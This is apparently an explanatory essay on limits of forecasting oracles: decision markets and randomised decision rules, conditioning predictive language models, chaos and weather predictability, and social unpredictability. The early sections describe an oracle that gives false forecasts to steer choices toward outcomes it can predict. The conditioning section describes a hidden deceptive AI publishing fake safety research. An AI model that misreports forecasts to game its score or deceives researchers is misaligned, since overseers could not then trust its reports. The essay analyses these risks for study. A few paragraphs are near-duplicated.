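If the oracle answers honestly, the hospital uses A, and the oracle's expected score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it claims that A works only 1% of the time and gives the true figure for B, the hospital uses B, and the expected score improves to 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The false forecast about A doesn't affect its score because nobody uses A. The oracle is again favoring predictable outcomes, but this is harder to detect than in the bank and coin examples, where the steering showed up as an error in the scored forecast. Here every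 scored forecast is correct, so the oracle would have a flawless record even though patients received a treatment that rarely works.

Othman and Sandholm first set out this problem formally in *Decision rules and decision markets* (2010). They found that a decision-maker who always picks the option that looks best can reward a single expert in a way that gets it to reveal honestly which option that is, but no scoring rule can make honesty about all the options the expert's strictly best strategy. According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), Oesterheld and Conitzer showed in 2020 that when the decision depends on the expert's reports, the decision-maker can get a truthful figure only for the expected value of the recommended option.

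A small change to the hospital's rule shows how that works. Give the oracle a bonus of 1 if the treatment succeeds, and subtract its Brier score. If the chance of success is p and the oracle says q, its expected reward is

p − [p(1 − p) + (q − p)²] = p² − (q − p)²

Higher scores are now better. An honest oracle's expected score is 0.36 if the hospital chooses treatment A and only 0.0025 if it chooses B, so the oracle does best if it reports 60% for A and the hospital chooses A. It can still report any figure for B without lowering its score, as long as the figure is low enough that the hospital chooses A.

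However, the bonus rewards the oracle when patients recover, and not only when it is accurate. That is harmless if "the treatment succeeds" captures everything people want, but no such measure exists for most large decisions. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) observe in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that anyone who could specify which outcomes were desirable and reward the predictions that produced them would in effect be building an agent.

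The bonus also fails when several forecasters compete, as they do in the decision markets that the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. A decision-maker opens one betting market for each option, reads the prices, picks an option and cancels the bets on the others. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. Current prices imply a 60% chance for developer A and an 80% chance for developer B. One expert believes the true chances are 70% and 80%.

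Each expert's pay depends on how much they improve on the previous forecast, so any bonus for success cancels out. This expert has nothing to add about B, and the manager will hire B, so an honest forecast earns them nothing. But if the expert pushes B's figure below 70%, the manager hires A, the expert gets paid for correcting A's figure, and nobody finds out that B would have been better.

### Choosing at random

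Chen and colleagues found a remedy. The decision-maker gives every option some chance of selection, including the ones that look bad, and divides each score by the chance that its option had. If option a has a chance dₐ of selection and an ordinary expected score of sₐ, an expert's total expected score is

Σ dₐ × (1 / dₐ) × sₐ = Σ sₐ

Each option's chance of being selected cancels out of the expert's expected score, which is the same as if the manager had tried every option and scored each forecast. The expert therefore gains nothing by influencing the choice.

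Say the manager pays $1,000 times the improvement in Brier score, and hires the favourite 95% of the time and the other developer 5% of the time. Scores for the less likely developer are then multiplied by 20. The lie in this table is moving B's figure down to 65%:

| What the expert reports | Expected pay if the manager always hires the favourite | Expected pay with random hiring and weighted scores |
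|---|---|---|
| A 70%, B 80% (honest) | $0 | $10.00 |
| A 70%, B 65% | $10 | −$12.50 |

With random hiring, the honest expert gets credit for the better figure for A even though the manager will probably hire B. The liar's figure for B is 15 points off. After hearing the liar, the manager hires B only one time in 20, but the penalty when that happens is 20 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also proved that this randomness is unavoidable. If an option has no chance of being selected, two experts who disagree only about that option must expect the same pay for the same report, so no payment scheme can make honesty strictly best for both. The guarantee covers only one forecast at a time, so an expert who trades repeatedly may still mislead the others early on and profit from correcting them later.

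The drawback is that the manager sometimes hires the wrong person. The harm is small in this example, since a 5% chance of hiring someone who is ten percentage points less likely to finish on time lowers the chance of success by half a point. But taking the same chance would be absurd if one of the options were a war.

The rarer the manager makes the bad choice, the more the manager could owe when it happens. An expert who moves A from 60% to 70% would ordinarily earn $70 if A finished on time. With a 5% chance of hiring A, the manager could owe $1,400, and with a 0.1% chance, $70,000. A manager who could pay at most $7,000 would have to give A at least a 1% chance. A machine doesn't need to be paid in dollars, but scaling up its rewards in the same way would make its training very noisy, because with a 0.1% chance, one answer in a thousand would count a thousand times as much as usual.

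The decision-maker has to act on the random draw, and this is the hardest drawback to avoid. Chen and colleagues admit that hiring the slower developer because a random draw said so is "simply not credible behavior". If experts expect the manager to ignore the draw, their old incentives return. One could bind the manager by contract or have somebody else carry out the draw, but people with the power to make large decisions can usually reverse them.

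Hanson has suggested versions that randomize only a small share of decisions. In *Decision Selection Bias* he imagines a decision-maker who commits to rolling two dice and, only if both show a one, flipping a coin to settle the policy. The useful forecasts are those conditional on that roll, which happens one time in 36. A LessWrong commenter called vin quotes another of his suggestions, to randomly reject about 5% of the changes one would otherwise have accepted. Cancelling a good reform is usually less alarming than adopting a bad one, but this method gives clean estimates only of what happens without the change. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) tries to avoid random decisions by scoring forecasts about rejected options against a proxy for the unobserved outcome, so the scores can be only as good as the proxy.

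Randomising also removes confounding, because a random choice doesn't depend on how full the reservoirs are. It is the most complete solution to both problems, but decision-makers are least likely to accept it. None of these schemes deals with a forecaster who cares which option is chosen. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) notes that earlier work on decision markets assumed experts had no direct interest in the decision. An oracle with its own goals would break that assumption.

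### The dispute over conditional markets

In 2025 these problems became the subject of a public argument about futarchy, Hanson's proposal for a government in which people vote on what they want and betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve it. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H, had already made the confounding objection, using an election as the example. Dynomight's version added that letting the market make the decision doesn't help.

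The argument uses two coins. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B lands the same way on every flip, and there's a 59% chance that it always lands heads. People buy contracts on each coin, and the coin with the higher contract price gets flipped. Each of its contracts pays $1 if it lands heads, and bets on the other coin are refunded. A is the better choice, but if traders expect to learn which way B lands before the market closes, they should bid more for B. If they learn that it always lands heads, its price rises, it gets flipped and they win. If they learn that it always lands tails, its price collapses and they get their money back.

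Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money betting site Manifold, set up this market. Coin B's nature was to be revealed 24 hours before the market closed. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, the site's newsletter, traders soon bid coin B up to 90%.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson replied that he had known about this bias since 1999. It arises only when traders set prices, then new information appears, and then somebody decides. He advises letting people with inside information trade, and announcing the time of the decision just beforehand, so that traders needn't fear that the decision will depend on something they don't know. In Bailey's market, the prices at the close were fine because by then everybody knew what coin B was.

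Dynomight had an answer to that too. Each day a random draw might close the market at once, or might reveal coin B, with equal chances. Traders never know which will come first. If B is leading, it gets flipped whenever the market closes early and also whenever it proves to be the heads kind, so the chance of heads given that B is flipped is

0.59 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) = 74%

The price of B should therefore stay near 74 cents until one of the two happens. Choosing a 59% coin over a 60% one does little harm, but the same formula gives 62 cents for a trick coin with only a 45% chance of heads. That price would still be higher than coin A's, so whenever the market closed early, the chosen coin would be 15 percentage points less likely to land heads than coin A.

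Hanson accepts that prices in this second case are badly biased. He proposes holding a separate market just before each possible decision, with three options: coin A, coin B, or wait. One reader of Dynomight's post offered a different defense of the markets, that the distortion mostly affects options that are unlikely to win. For example, traders might overpay for "cut off the left leg" as a cancer treatment while they expect a refund, but they would sell if their bids were about to cause the amputation. This is a fair point about the amputation, but the 45% coin shows that a bad option can sometimes remain the leading one.

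The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Dynomight thinks people should run more conditional markets but read them with the same suspicion as observational statistics, and both writers agree that random decisions fix the problem. The remaining question is how often real decision-makers act on information that traders lack. This seems common in government, since officials see secret reports, make private promises and change their minds, and few ministries would let their own staff bet on policy. Experiments have settled little. In a second test on Manifold, traders used conditional markets to choose moves against a single opponent at rock-paper-scissors and won 4–3. Random play would do at least that well about half the time.

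### Conditioning a predictive model

Hubinger and colleagues want to use conditional forecasts on a much larger scale. They treat a language model as a predictor of what will appear in a stream of data, as if it were predicting the view from a set of cameras pointed at the world. A prompt then works as a condition, and the model predicts what text would come next given that the prompt exists. Users would describe circumstances in which people had done good work and have a powerful model predict that work, rather than ask it for advice. In the main example, AI safety research, someone might condition on the web address of a research forum and a date in 2050, and read the predicted posts.

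Small trials with GPT-3.5 show both the appeal and the weakness of conditioning a model's predictions. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution exists. Given the same title as that of a technical report from ARC, a research group, it wrote that the report presented a full solution. The condition changed what kind of document the model predicted, but it didn't show that the model was using its full ability to solve the problem.

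Conditioning is limited partly by confounding. A user can condition a model only on observations, such as a camera picture of a diamond in a vault, and not on the fact that the diamond is there. For every condition, the model guesses at the causes that would best explain the observation, and users don't see most of these guesses. For example, if the condition is that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco area, a model with little information about him may infer that he has gone home to his family. If the model has information that he grew up in that area, it may instead infer an earthquake.

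These guesses become dangerous when the condition is very unlikely. An exceptionally strong chess game probably came from people in 1990, but almost certainly from a machine by 2022. As an example with invented numbers, suppose there is a 0.1% chance that human researchers will publish an apparent solution to AI safety this year. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that a hidden, deceptive AI exists, and a 20% chance that such an AI would publish a fake solution. The fake is then twice as likely as the human work (0.2% versus 0.1%), so a model conditioned on seeing a solution should mostly predict text written to fool its readers. This can be harmful even if the model is neither malicious nor especially clever.

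This undermines the plan in the worlds where people would need it most, because the predicted research is probably sound if dangerous AIs are unlikely but probably unsound if they are likely. The suggested remedies are to condition on worlds that contain no powerful AIs, and never to request work much better than the model can produce, since that makes a machine author more likely without improving the answer. Both should help somewhat, but Hubinger and colleagues expect careful conditioning to stop being safe beyond roughly the level of the best work any person or group could produce.

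They name several other difficulties:

- A model trained only on past text may not predict the future at all. GPT-3.5 seemed to treat documents with future dates as present-day fiction. Training on text in order of date, or labelled with its date, might correct this.
- Forecasts can still fulfil themselves, and other predictors can defeat the purpose of hiding one model's answer, as they can with a counterfactual oracle.
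- The model might conclude that its data come from a simulation run by some future AI, and predict whatever that AI would make happen next.

Hubinger and colleagues still considered this the safest known way to get human-level or slightly better work from such models. That judgement depends on the model being a predictor, and they were unsure whether that describes models that developers have trained further with rewards. Their paper explains how to phrase a condition, and what can go wrong, much better than it explains how to find out whether the resulting answer is true.

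### Tests on language models

There is very little direct evidence on how well language models forecast the effects of a choice. Most tests use ordinary questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that writes and resolves such questions automatically. It calls questions of the form "If policy X is enacted, will outcome Y occur?" a promising extension. Those questions would resolve only if the policy were enacted, and they would measure P(Y | X), the probability of Y given that X is enacted. A model could therefore score well while being badly wrong about what the policy does.

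A simulated world avoids this problem because researchers can run it twice. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight. A model reads a report on the game at turn 60 and forecasts, for instance, whether one civilisation's treasury will exceed some amount by turn 90. To test causal forecasts, the researchers copy the saved game, make one change, either switching a civilisation's government to a republic or adding 500 gold to its treasury, and continue the game from the altered copy.

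All nine models in the comparison gained on average from the information about the change. The average gain ranged from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold, apparently in Brier points. These gains are modest, and the models weren't very good at the game to begin with. Their average Brier scores on plain yes-or-no questions ranged from 0.220 to 0.313, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%.

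As a check, Lee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 a condition that changed nothing, and its Brier score stayed at about 0.17. With the real condition, a switch to a republic, the score rose to 0.360, so the model was responding to the condition's content and not merely its wording. But the higher score is much worse, which is hard to reconcile with the positive gains. Lee and colleagues call these pilots demonstrations.

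Freeciv is also easier to forecast than the real world. Its rules specify what a republic does, and language models may well have been trained on players' guides that explain them. Its computer opponents follow fixed rules too. No such guide exists for a real change of government. The method could still become much more informative. Lee and colleagues suggest playing the same position forward many times with different random events, so that forecasts could be compared with something close to the true probability instead of one lucky or unlucky result. Doing this for both the original and the altered game would measure the effect of the change.

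Outside simulations, the closest way to compare what happens under each choice is a randomised trial. If researchers randomly choose which schools get free meals, the difference between the two groups measures the effect, and they can score a model's forecast of that difference if it was made before the results came out. Trials cover only choices that people can make many times and are willing to leave to chance, so they can't test a model's forecast about firing a particular chief executive or enforcing a no-fly zone.

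## Physical and computational limits on prediction

Weather forecasting is free of most of the problems that arise when people act on forecasts. Forecasters know the physical laws involved and can check their predictions every day, yet they can usefully forecast a particular day's weather only about ten days ahead. An oracle might have better instruments, a faster computer and a better model than any weather service, but how much these would help depends on what causes the limit.

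### Small errors that double

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published three short equations, loosely based on a heated fluid, in which two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different results. Mathematicians call this sensitive dependence on initial conditions, and it is the main feature of chaos.

A rule simple enough to do by hand behaves the same way. The rule is to take a number between 0 and 1, double it, and drop the digit to the left of the decimal point. If one person starts from 0.3123 and another from 0.3124, after ten steps they have 0.7952 and 0.8976, and after thirteen they have 0.3616 and 0.1808. The gap doubles at every step until it is about as large as the whole range. Anyone who knew the starting number exactly could work out every later one, because the rule involves no randomness.

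If small errors grow at a steady rate λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, the time before a forecast becomes useless is

T = (1/λ) · ln(tolerated error / initial error)

Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days, so λ is ln 2 ÷ 2, or about 0.35 per day. If the initial error is 1% of the tolerable error, the horizon is ln(100) ÷ 0.35, or about 13 days. Making the initial error a thousand times smaller adds only about 20 days. Forecasting a particular day a year ahead would require an initial error about 10⁵⁵ times smaller than the tolerable one.

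The formula assumes that the model is perfect and that errors double at the same rate however small they are. Under those assumptions, more precise measurement always improves the forecast, though it becomes very difficult to achieve.

### When better measurement stops helping

*The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (Lorenz, 1969) argues that better instruments leave errors only in smaller features of the atmosphere, where they grow faster and then spread to larger ones. The errors grow faster there because small features change more quickly. A thundercloud can form in an hour, while a large storm system takes days to develop.

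Suppose, with invented numbers, that an error takes five days to spread from features 500 km across to features 1,000 km across. It takes three days to spread from 250 km to 500 km, and each further step down in size takes 60% as long as the one above it. The total can never exceed

5 + 3 + 1.8 + 1.08 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.6) = 12.5 days

| Size of the features where errors remain | Days until features 1,000 km across go wrong |
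|---|---|
| 500 km | 5.0 |
| 250 km | 8.0 |
| 31 km | 11.5 |
| 1 km | 12.4 |
| 1 m | 12.5 |

Improving the measurements from 1 km to 1 m extends the forecast by less than two hours. Lorenz proposed that a system with a fixed limit on how far ahead it can be predicted is "observationally indistinguishable" from one that doesn't follow fixed laws, even though it does. Many meteorologists reserve the term "butterfly effect" for this claim, since in ordinary chaos better measurements can always extend the forecast.

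Prediction has this ceiling if small motions carry enough energy. In Lorenz's model, the horizon is finite if energy falls off more slowly than the inverse cube of the wavenumber (the number of waves that fit into a given distance). The atmosphere seems to meet this condition at scales below a few hundred kilometres. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows with many scales of motion*, the main objection to Lorenz's model is that it combines equations for two-dimensional flow with an energy pattern that doesn't suit them at the scale of large weather systems. His calculation shows how a finite horizon could arise, but is a poor guide to its length in the atmosphere.

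### The two-week estimate

The best-known modern estimate comes from Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* They used the model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which divides the globe into cells about 9 km across. Starting from each of six dates in December 2015 and June 2016, they ran ten forecasts whose initial states differed by as much as the uncertainty in present measurements, then ten more with differences a tenth as large.

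With realistic differences, the forecasts took 10 to 12 days to become no more alike than random weather for the season, and with the smaller differences they took 14 to 15 days. On 8 January 2016, for example, northern Europe was having a severe cold spell that the main forecast had missed 15 days earlier. One of the slightly altered forecasts missed it too, and predicted extreme cold over most of the United States, where temperatures turned out normal or a little warm.

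Zhang and colleagues fitted the growth of the error with the equation

dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε)

where ε is the squared error as a share of its maximum. The a term is ordinary chaos, in which errors grow in proportion to their size. The b term is new error that keeps arriving from small-scale processes such as thunderstorms. While the error is small, the last factor hardly matters, and the time it takes to grow from ε₀ to a tolerated level E is

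T = (1/a) · ln[(aE + b) / (aε₀ + b)]

If b is zero, this is the earlier horizon formula, and T grows without limit as ε₀ shrinks. If b is above zero, the horizon is finite even with perfect measurement (ε₀ = 0). The fitted curve suggests that once errors are a tenth of today's, reducing them further would extend the horizon by only hours or minutes.

Weather forecasts can still improve a good deal before they reach the limit of predictability. Cutting the error in their starting conditions by 20% would add an estimated one day of useful forecasting, halving it would add two, and cutting it by 90% would add up to five. Features less than 200 km across have much shorter horizons, under three days. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that errors in large features may often be what limits regional forecasts, so an oracle's owner might gain more from better measurements over the oceans than from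 tracking every cloud.

These experiments compare a model with itself, so they assume that errors grow in the real atmosphere as they do in the model. Zhang and colleagues think a more detailed model would probably show faster growth at small scales, which would make the two-week estimate slightly optimistic. They could do only one pair of runs on a finer model, with 3 km cells, and the results were similar. In other simulations, the limit was about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

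*How far ahead can we predict the weather?* in Physics World describes a much longer figure from Wei Zhang and Zoltan Toth. They argue that predictability must end once sunlight has replaced all the energy in the atmosphere, because the details of the incoming light are random. That takes about 129 days. This is an upper bound and doesn't show that errors would stay small for nearly that long, so it is compatible with a limit of two weeks.

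### What AI weather models show

An AI weather model learns from about 40 years of reconstructed global weather to predict the atmosphere some hours ahead. It makes longer forecasts by using each prediction as the starting point for the next. The best of these models beat conventional ones on forecasts up to ten days ahead. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) used one of them, GraphCast, to challenge the two-week limit.

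"Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model" used the model GraphCast to produce forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020. For each, it repeatedly adjusted the starting state until the forecast came as close as possible to the actual weather over the next two weeks. This reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, the paper fitted 32 days instead, and those forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days by the usual standard.

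Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments require knowing the outcome. But Vonich and Hakim claim that suitable starting states exist. They argue that if errors from small storms ruin large-scale forecasts within two weeks, no starting state should let a model follow the real atmosphere for a month.

This inference is reasonable if the adjustments mostly corrected mistakes in the measured weather. But chaos also makes it easier to compensate for a model's own faults, because someone who knows the outcome can choose tiny changes that have large effects later. This seems to have happened to some extent, since the same starting states helped a second AI model, Pangu-Weather, much less. Its improvement peaked at four days, when its error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

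In a later paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted GraphCast's parameters instead of the starting states, separately for each of 36 dates. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting states. Because both adjustments work about equally well, a good fit can't show whether the starting state or the model was wrong. When the researchers accepted only changes to the starting state that also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast, the starting state's contribution to GraphCast's error fell from 79% to 31%. They now say they are less certain that the 30-day result shows a longer natural limit.

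A separate objection is that AI models may not reproduce the rapid growth of small errors that limits prediction. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran Pangu-Weather from starting states that differed very slightly. The differences grew slowly, with no sign of the rapid early growth that occurs in conventional models. Such a model will appear to have a long forecast horizon even if the atmosphere does not have one.

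Newer models haven't removed this objection. In 2026, Selz and Craig's *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* extended the test to six AI models, and none reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed fast early error growth, but it came from numerical noise and in some cases disappeared when the model ran on a different kind of processor. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, report similar problems in four models that produce sets of forecasts. Their evidence is more limited because it comes from a single start date. Also, at scales of around 400 km, three of the four models started with nearly the maximum possible spread, so the test at those scales depends mostly on the fourth.

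Vonich and Hakim reply that the missing growth may not be a defect, since small-scale errors might affect large-scale weather only weakly. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, offer a different explanation that seems more convincing. They built AI models of a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Models trained only on the slow variables, sampled at wide intervals, forecast those variables about seven times more accurately than models trained on all the variables in full detail. But only the models trained on detailed data showed anything like the butterfly effect. The training data for real weather models also leave out small, fast motions, so the models learn the average effect of thunderstorms without following each one.

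Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with different time steps, showed the same trade-off. The version that moves 24 hours at a time was skilful for 9.3 days. The version that moves one hour at a time was skilful for only 2.0 days, and it showed much faster growth of small errors. (This comparison is less clean than the toy one, because the hourly version has to run 24 times as often and so has more chances to go wrong.)

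Leaving out the butterfly effect can improve a forecast, but it doesn't make the atmosphere more predictable, because real thunderstorms still disturb the weather. The better test is how far ahead AI models can forecast without hindsight, which is still about nine or ten days for large weather patterns. Two weeks remains a well-supported estimate of the limit for daily weather outside the tropics, though nobody has proved it.

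### Processes with no known shortcut

Perfect measurement wouldn't make every process predictable, because working out the result can take too long. The doubling rule has a shortcut, since multiplying the starting number by 2¹⁰⁰ and dropping the whole part gives the hundredth number faster than doing each step in turn.

Many equally simple rules have no known shortcut. One such rule fills in a grid of black and white squares row by row. Each square's colour depends on the three nearest squares in the row above. It is black if the left one is black and the other two are white, or if the left one is white and at least one of the other two is black. The first row is endless and white except for one black square. Even with the rule and the first row known exactly, the only known way to find the colour of the square directly below that black one, in a very distant row, is to do work comparable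 to filling in all the rows before it.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to find its outcome than to simulate each step. He thinks such processes are common in nature, but this has not been proved. Mathematicians have proved that some computations have no large shortcut, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single program can correctly determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Neither result shows that a particular storm or stock market lacks a shortcut.

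An oracle also doesn't need a shortcut if its computer is faster than the process. Weather services calculate ten days of weather in much less than ten days, partly because they leave out most of the detail. The limit matters more when the event is a huge calculation. Suppose a laboratory will run the world's fastest computer for six months to find a number, and someone asks an oracle whether that number will be even. Without comparable hardware or new mathematics, the oracle might be unable to give a better forecast than 50%.

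### Predicting a world that contains the predictor

Another limit would remain even if the oracle had unlimited speed. Suppose an engineer connects a lamp to the oracle's display so that the lamp will be lit at noon if the display shows "no" and dark if it shows "yes". Just before noon, somebody asks the oracle whether the lamp will be lit at noon. Either answer will be wrong, no matter how well the oracle models the circuit.

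Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, turned this kind of contradiction into a general theorem. He treats anything that observes, predicts or remembers as an "inference device" within the universe it answers questions about, and proves that every such device has something it can't reliably infer. The result doesn't depend on the laws of physics, so it would hold even in a universe without chaos or quantum randomness. Wolpert compares it to Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will halt.

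The theorem relies on a strict meaning of "infer". *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) gives the example of a device that predicts the state of the sky at noon. The device counts as successful only if its answer is guaranteed to be correct whichever question about the sky it receives. A device that is right 99.9% of the time would be an extraordinary forecaster but would fail this standard.

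The theorem also doesn't show that anyone would want to know the things a device can't infer. The lamp is a contrived case, and the engineer could remove the contradiction by disconnecting the lamp from the display. The water authority with its rigid rationing rule is a more practical case, and hiding the forecast from the authority would also remove the contradiction. Wolpert rules out an oracle that is guaranteed to be right about everything, including itself, but not one that is right about nearly every question people would ask.

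He also shows that no universe can contain more than one "strong" inference device, his equivalent of a computer that can imitate any other. At most one of two rival oracles could therefore be such a device, though both could still predict the weather very well.

### Exact states and averages

Chaos limits forecasts of exact states much more than forecasts of averages. Take the doubling rule, which doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole part. Somebody who knows the starting number to four decimal places can't predict the hundredth number, because the paths from even 0.3123 and 0.3124 soon separate. But for almost every starting number, about a quarter of all later numbers are below 0.25 and the long-run average is 0.5, so errors in the starting number have little effect on a forecast of the average over a million steps.

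Climate can be predicted further ahead than weather because it consists of averages and other statistics of the weather over many years, which depend more on things like sunlight, the oceans and greenhouse gases than on today's wind. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on 14 July next year, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. An oracle asked about rain on that day could give the usual frequency for the date, perhaps adjusted slightly for a warm ocean. It could give a much more useful answer to a farmer who asks how many dry summers to expect in the next 20 years.

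Between two weeks and two months ahead, a period called the "predictability desert", forecasters have to predict whatever changes slowly. *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) argues that AI models do badly there because they are trained to predict fine details that nobody can know so far ahead. Its own model discards those details and forecasts only the slow components. Its forecasts are roughly as good as ECMWF's physics-based ones, and better on several measures at five to six weeks. Observations also cover only a few decades, so they contain few examples of slow changes. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) therefore trained a model on more than 10,000 years of simulated climate and reached skill comparable to ECMWF's system for this range.

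An AI model that forecasts next week's weather well may still get long-term averages wrong. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine such models for a simulated year. Some runs became numerically unstable, some drifted away from realistic conditions, and some lost the seasonal cycle. But stable models produced distinct weather from different starting states, so they weren't just replaying their training data.

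Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that AI models trained on detailed climate simulations can closely reproduce many of the simulations' statistics. They are more worried about changes in climate, because simplified models that omit variables can respond incorrectly when conditions change. The University of Chicago's *AI is good at weather forecasting. Can it predict freak weather events?* reports that neural networks couldn't forecast events beyond the range of their training data. A much warmer climate would be outside that range in many places, so a model's accuracy on recent decades is weak evidence that it will be accurate for 2080.

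Averages are also only as predictable as the conditions that produce them. How warm the 2080s will be depends partly on how much carbon dioxide people emit before then. Climate scientists therefore make a separate forecast for each of several possible emissions paths, and their physical models don't predict which path people will take.

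## Why social events are hard to predict

Which emissions path people follow depends on elections, inventions and habits, and nobody has equations for these as good as the ones for moving air. History also happens only once, so it is hard to tell whether a hit song was bound to become one. Three studies tried to measure how predictable it was what happened to particular songs, posts and families. Better records can supply missing data and a more capable system can improve a weak method, but forecasts can also fail because of irreducible uncertainty, which an oracle could do nothing about.

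### The same songs in eight worlds

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an experiment that let the same music market develop several times. On a website built for the study, 14,341 people, mostly visitors to a site for teenagers, could play, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were randomly assigned to one of eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. The download counts in every world started at zero.

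In an experiment on a music download site, listeners in eight separate groups, called worlds, could see how many times others in their world had downloaded each song. Popular songs got a larger share of the downloads in every world than they did in a comparison group that saw no counts. A song's share also differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the comparison group, so its success was harder to predict. Both effects grew in a second experiment, where the site listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. The best songs, judged by their share in the comparison group, never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

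A simple game shows how copying can make outcomes hard to predict. Put one red and one blue ball in a bag, draw one at random, return it with another of the same colour, and repeat. The share of red balls eventually settles, with every value between 0 and 100% equally likely. Before the first draw, the best forecast of the final share is 50%, with a typical error of 29 percentage points. After 100 draws, the typical error is at most five points, because the early draws have largely fixed the result.

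Every world had the same songs, so missing data about the songs can't explain the differences between worlds. Better methods wouldn't have helped much either, because the worlds differed in who happened to arrive early and what they clicked on, and the site assigned people at random. For a forecast made before the launch, that uncertainty is about as close to irreducible as a social experiment can get.

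The experiment doesn't show how large that uncertainty is in the real music business. Salganik, Dodds and Watts expect social influence to be stronger there, because of critics, advertising and friends. But a record company knows which songs it is about to advertise, which gives a forecaster information that nobody had in the experiment. A later experiment with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, showed people false rankings that presented the least popular songs as the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

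### How far a post will spread

Researchers can't release the same tweet into separate copies of Twitter and compare the results, but they can study many tweets on the real site. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) collected 852 million tweets with links from February 2015 and predicted how many times each would be retweeted, using only information available before it was posted. Including data from a tweet's first hour would have made the task much easier, because early retweets are a strong clue to the final total.

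They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation that a forecast explains:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the forecasts) / (mean squared error of always giving the average)

R² is 1 for a perfect forecaster and 0 for someone who always gives the average. For yes-or-no questions, it compares the forecaster's Brier score with the score from always giving the average. In the rainy town, the forecaster with satellite pictures scored 0.150, while always saying 30% scored 0.210, so the forecaster's R² is 0.29.

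A tweet's content explained almost none of the variation in its success, with R² below 0.05 even when the past success of the same link was included. Basic facts about the author, such as the number of followers, raised R² to nearly 0.2. Adding the success of the author's earlier tweets raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for the tweets with the most complete information. The success of the author's earlier tweets alone predicted almost as well as all the factors combined.

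Martin and colleagues took this as a sign that much of the remaining error was due to luck. But some of it could also have come from factors missing from all their data, such as other news that afternoon. So they built an artificial network of 7 million users in which posts spread like an infection, and ran 8 billion simulations. In the simulations, a forecaster could know exactly how contagious each post was and who started it, which left luck as the only source of error.

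When all posts were equally contagious, this perfect knowledge gave an R² of 0.93. When contagiousness varied by just 15% between posts, the highest possible R² fell to 0.60. Variation probably makes posts harder to predict because the most contagious ones occasionally spread very widely, and how widely is mostly luck. Small errors in estimating contagiousness also made predictions much worse. In one set of simulations, R² dropped from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the typical error grew from 20% to 30%.

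These ceilings come from the simulation, and the real one is unknown. The best model of the real data left 52% of the variation unexplained. If the real ceiling is 0.60, luck accounts for about three quarters of that error. If it is 0.93, luck accounts for about an eighth, and most of the error comes from missing data or weak methods.

### Six outcomes for 4,242 families

The Fragile Families Challenge tested predictions about individual lives. It used a study of children born in large American cities around 2000, which had interviewed parents, teachers and eventually the children themselves. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, gave researchers 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine. The task was to predict six outcomes at age 15:

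- the child's school grades
- the child's "grit", or perseverance
- whether the family had been evicted
- how much material hardship it had suffered
- whether the main caregiver had lost a job
- whether the main caregiver had taken part in job training

The teams could see these outcomes for half of the families and had to predict them for the others. This made the task easier than real forecasting, where nobody's outcome is available yet.

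The best of the 160 teams reached an R² of about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A model with four variables did only slightly worse than the best entries and beat many of the others. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and education when the child was born, and an earlier measure of the outcome or of something closely related.

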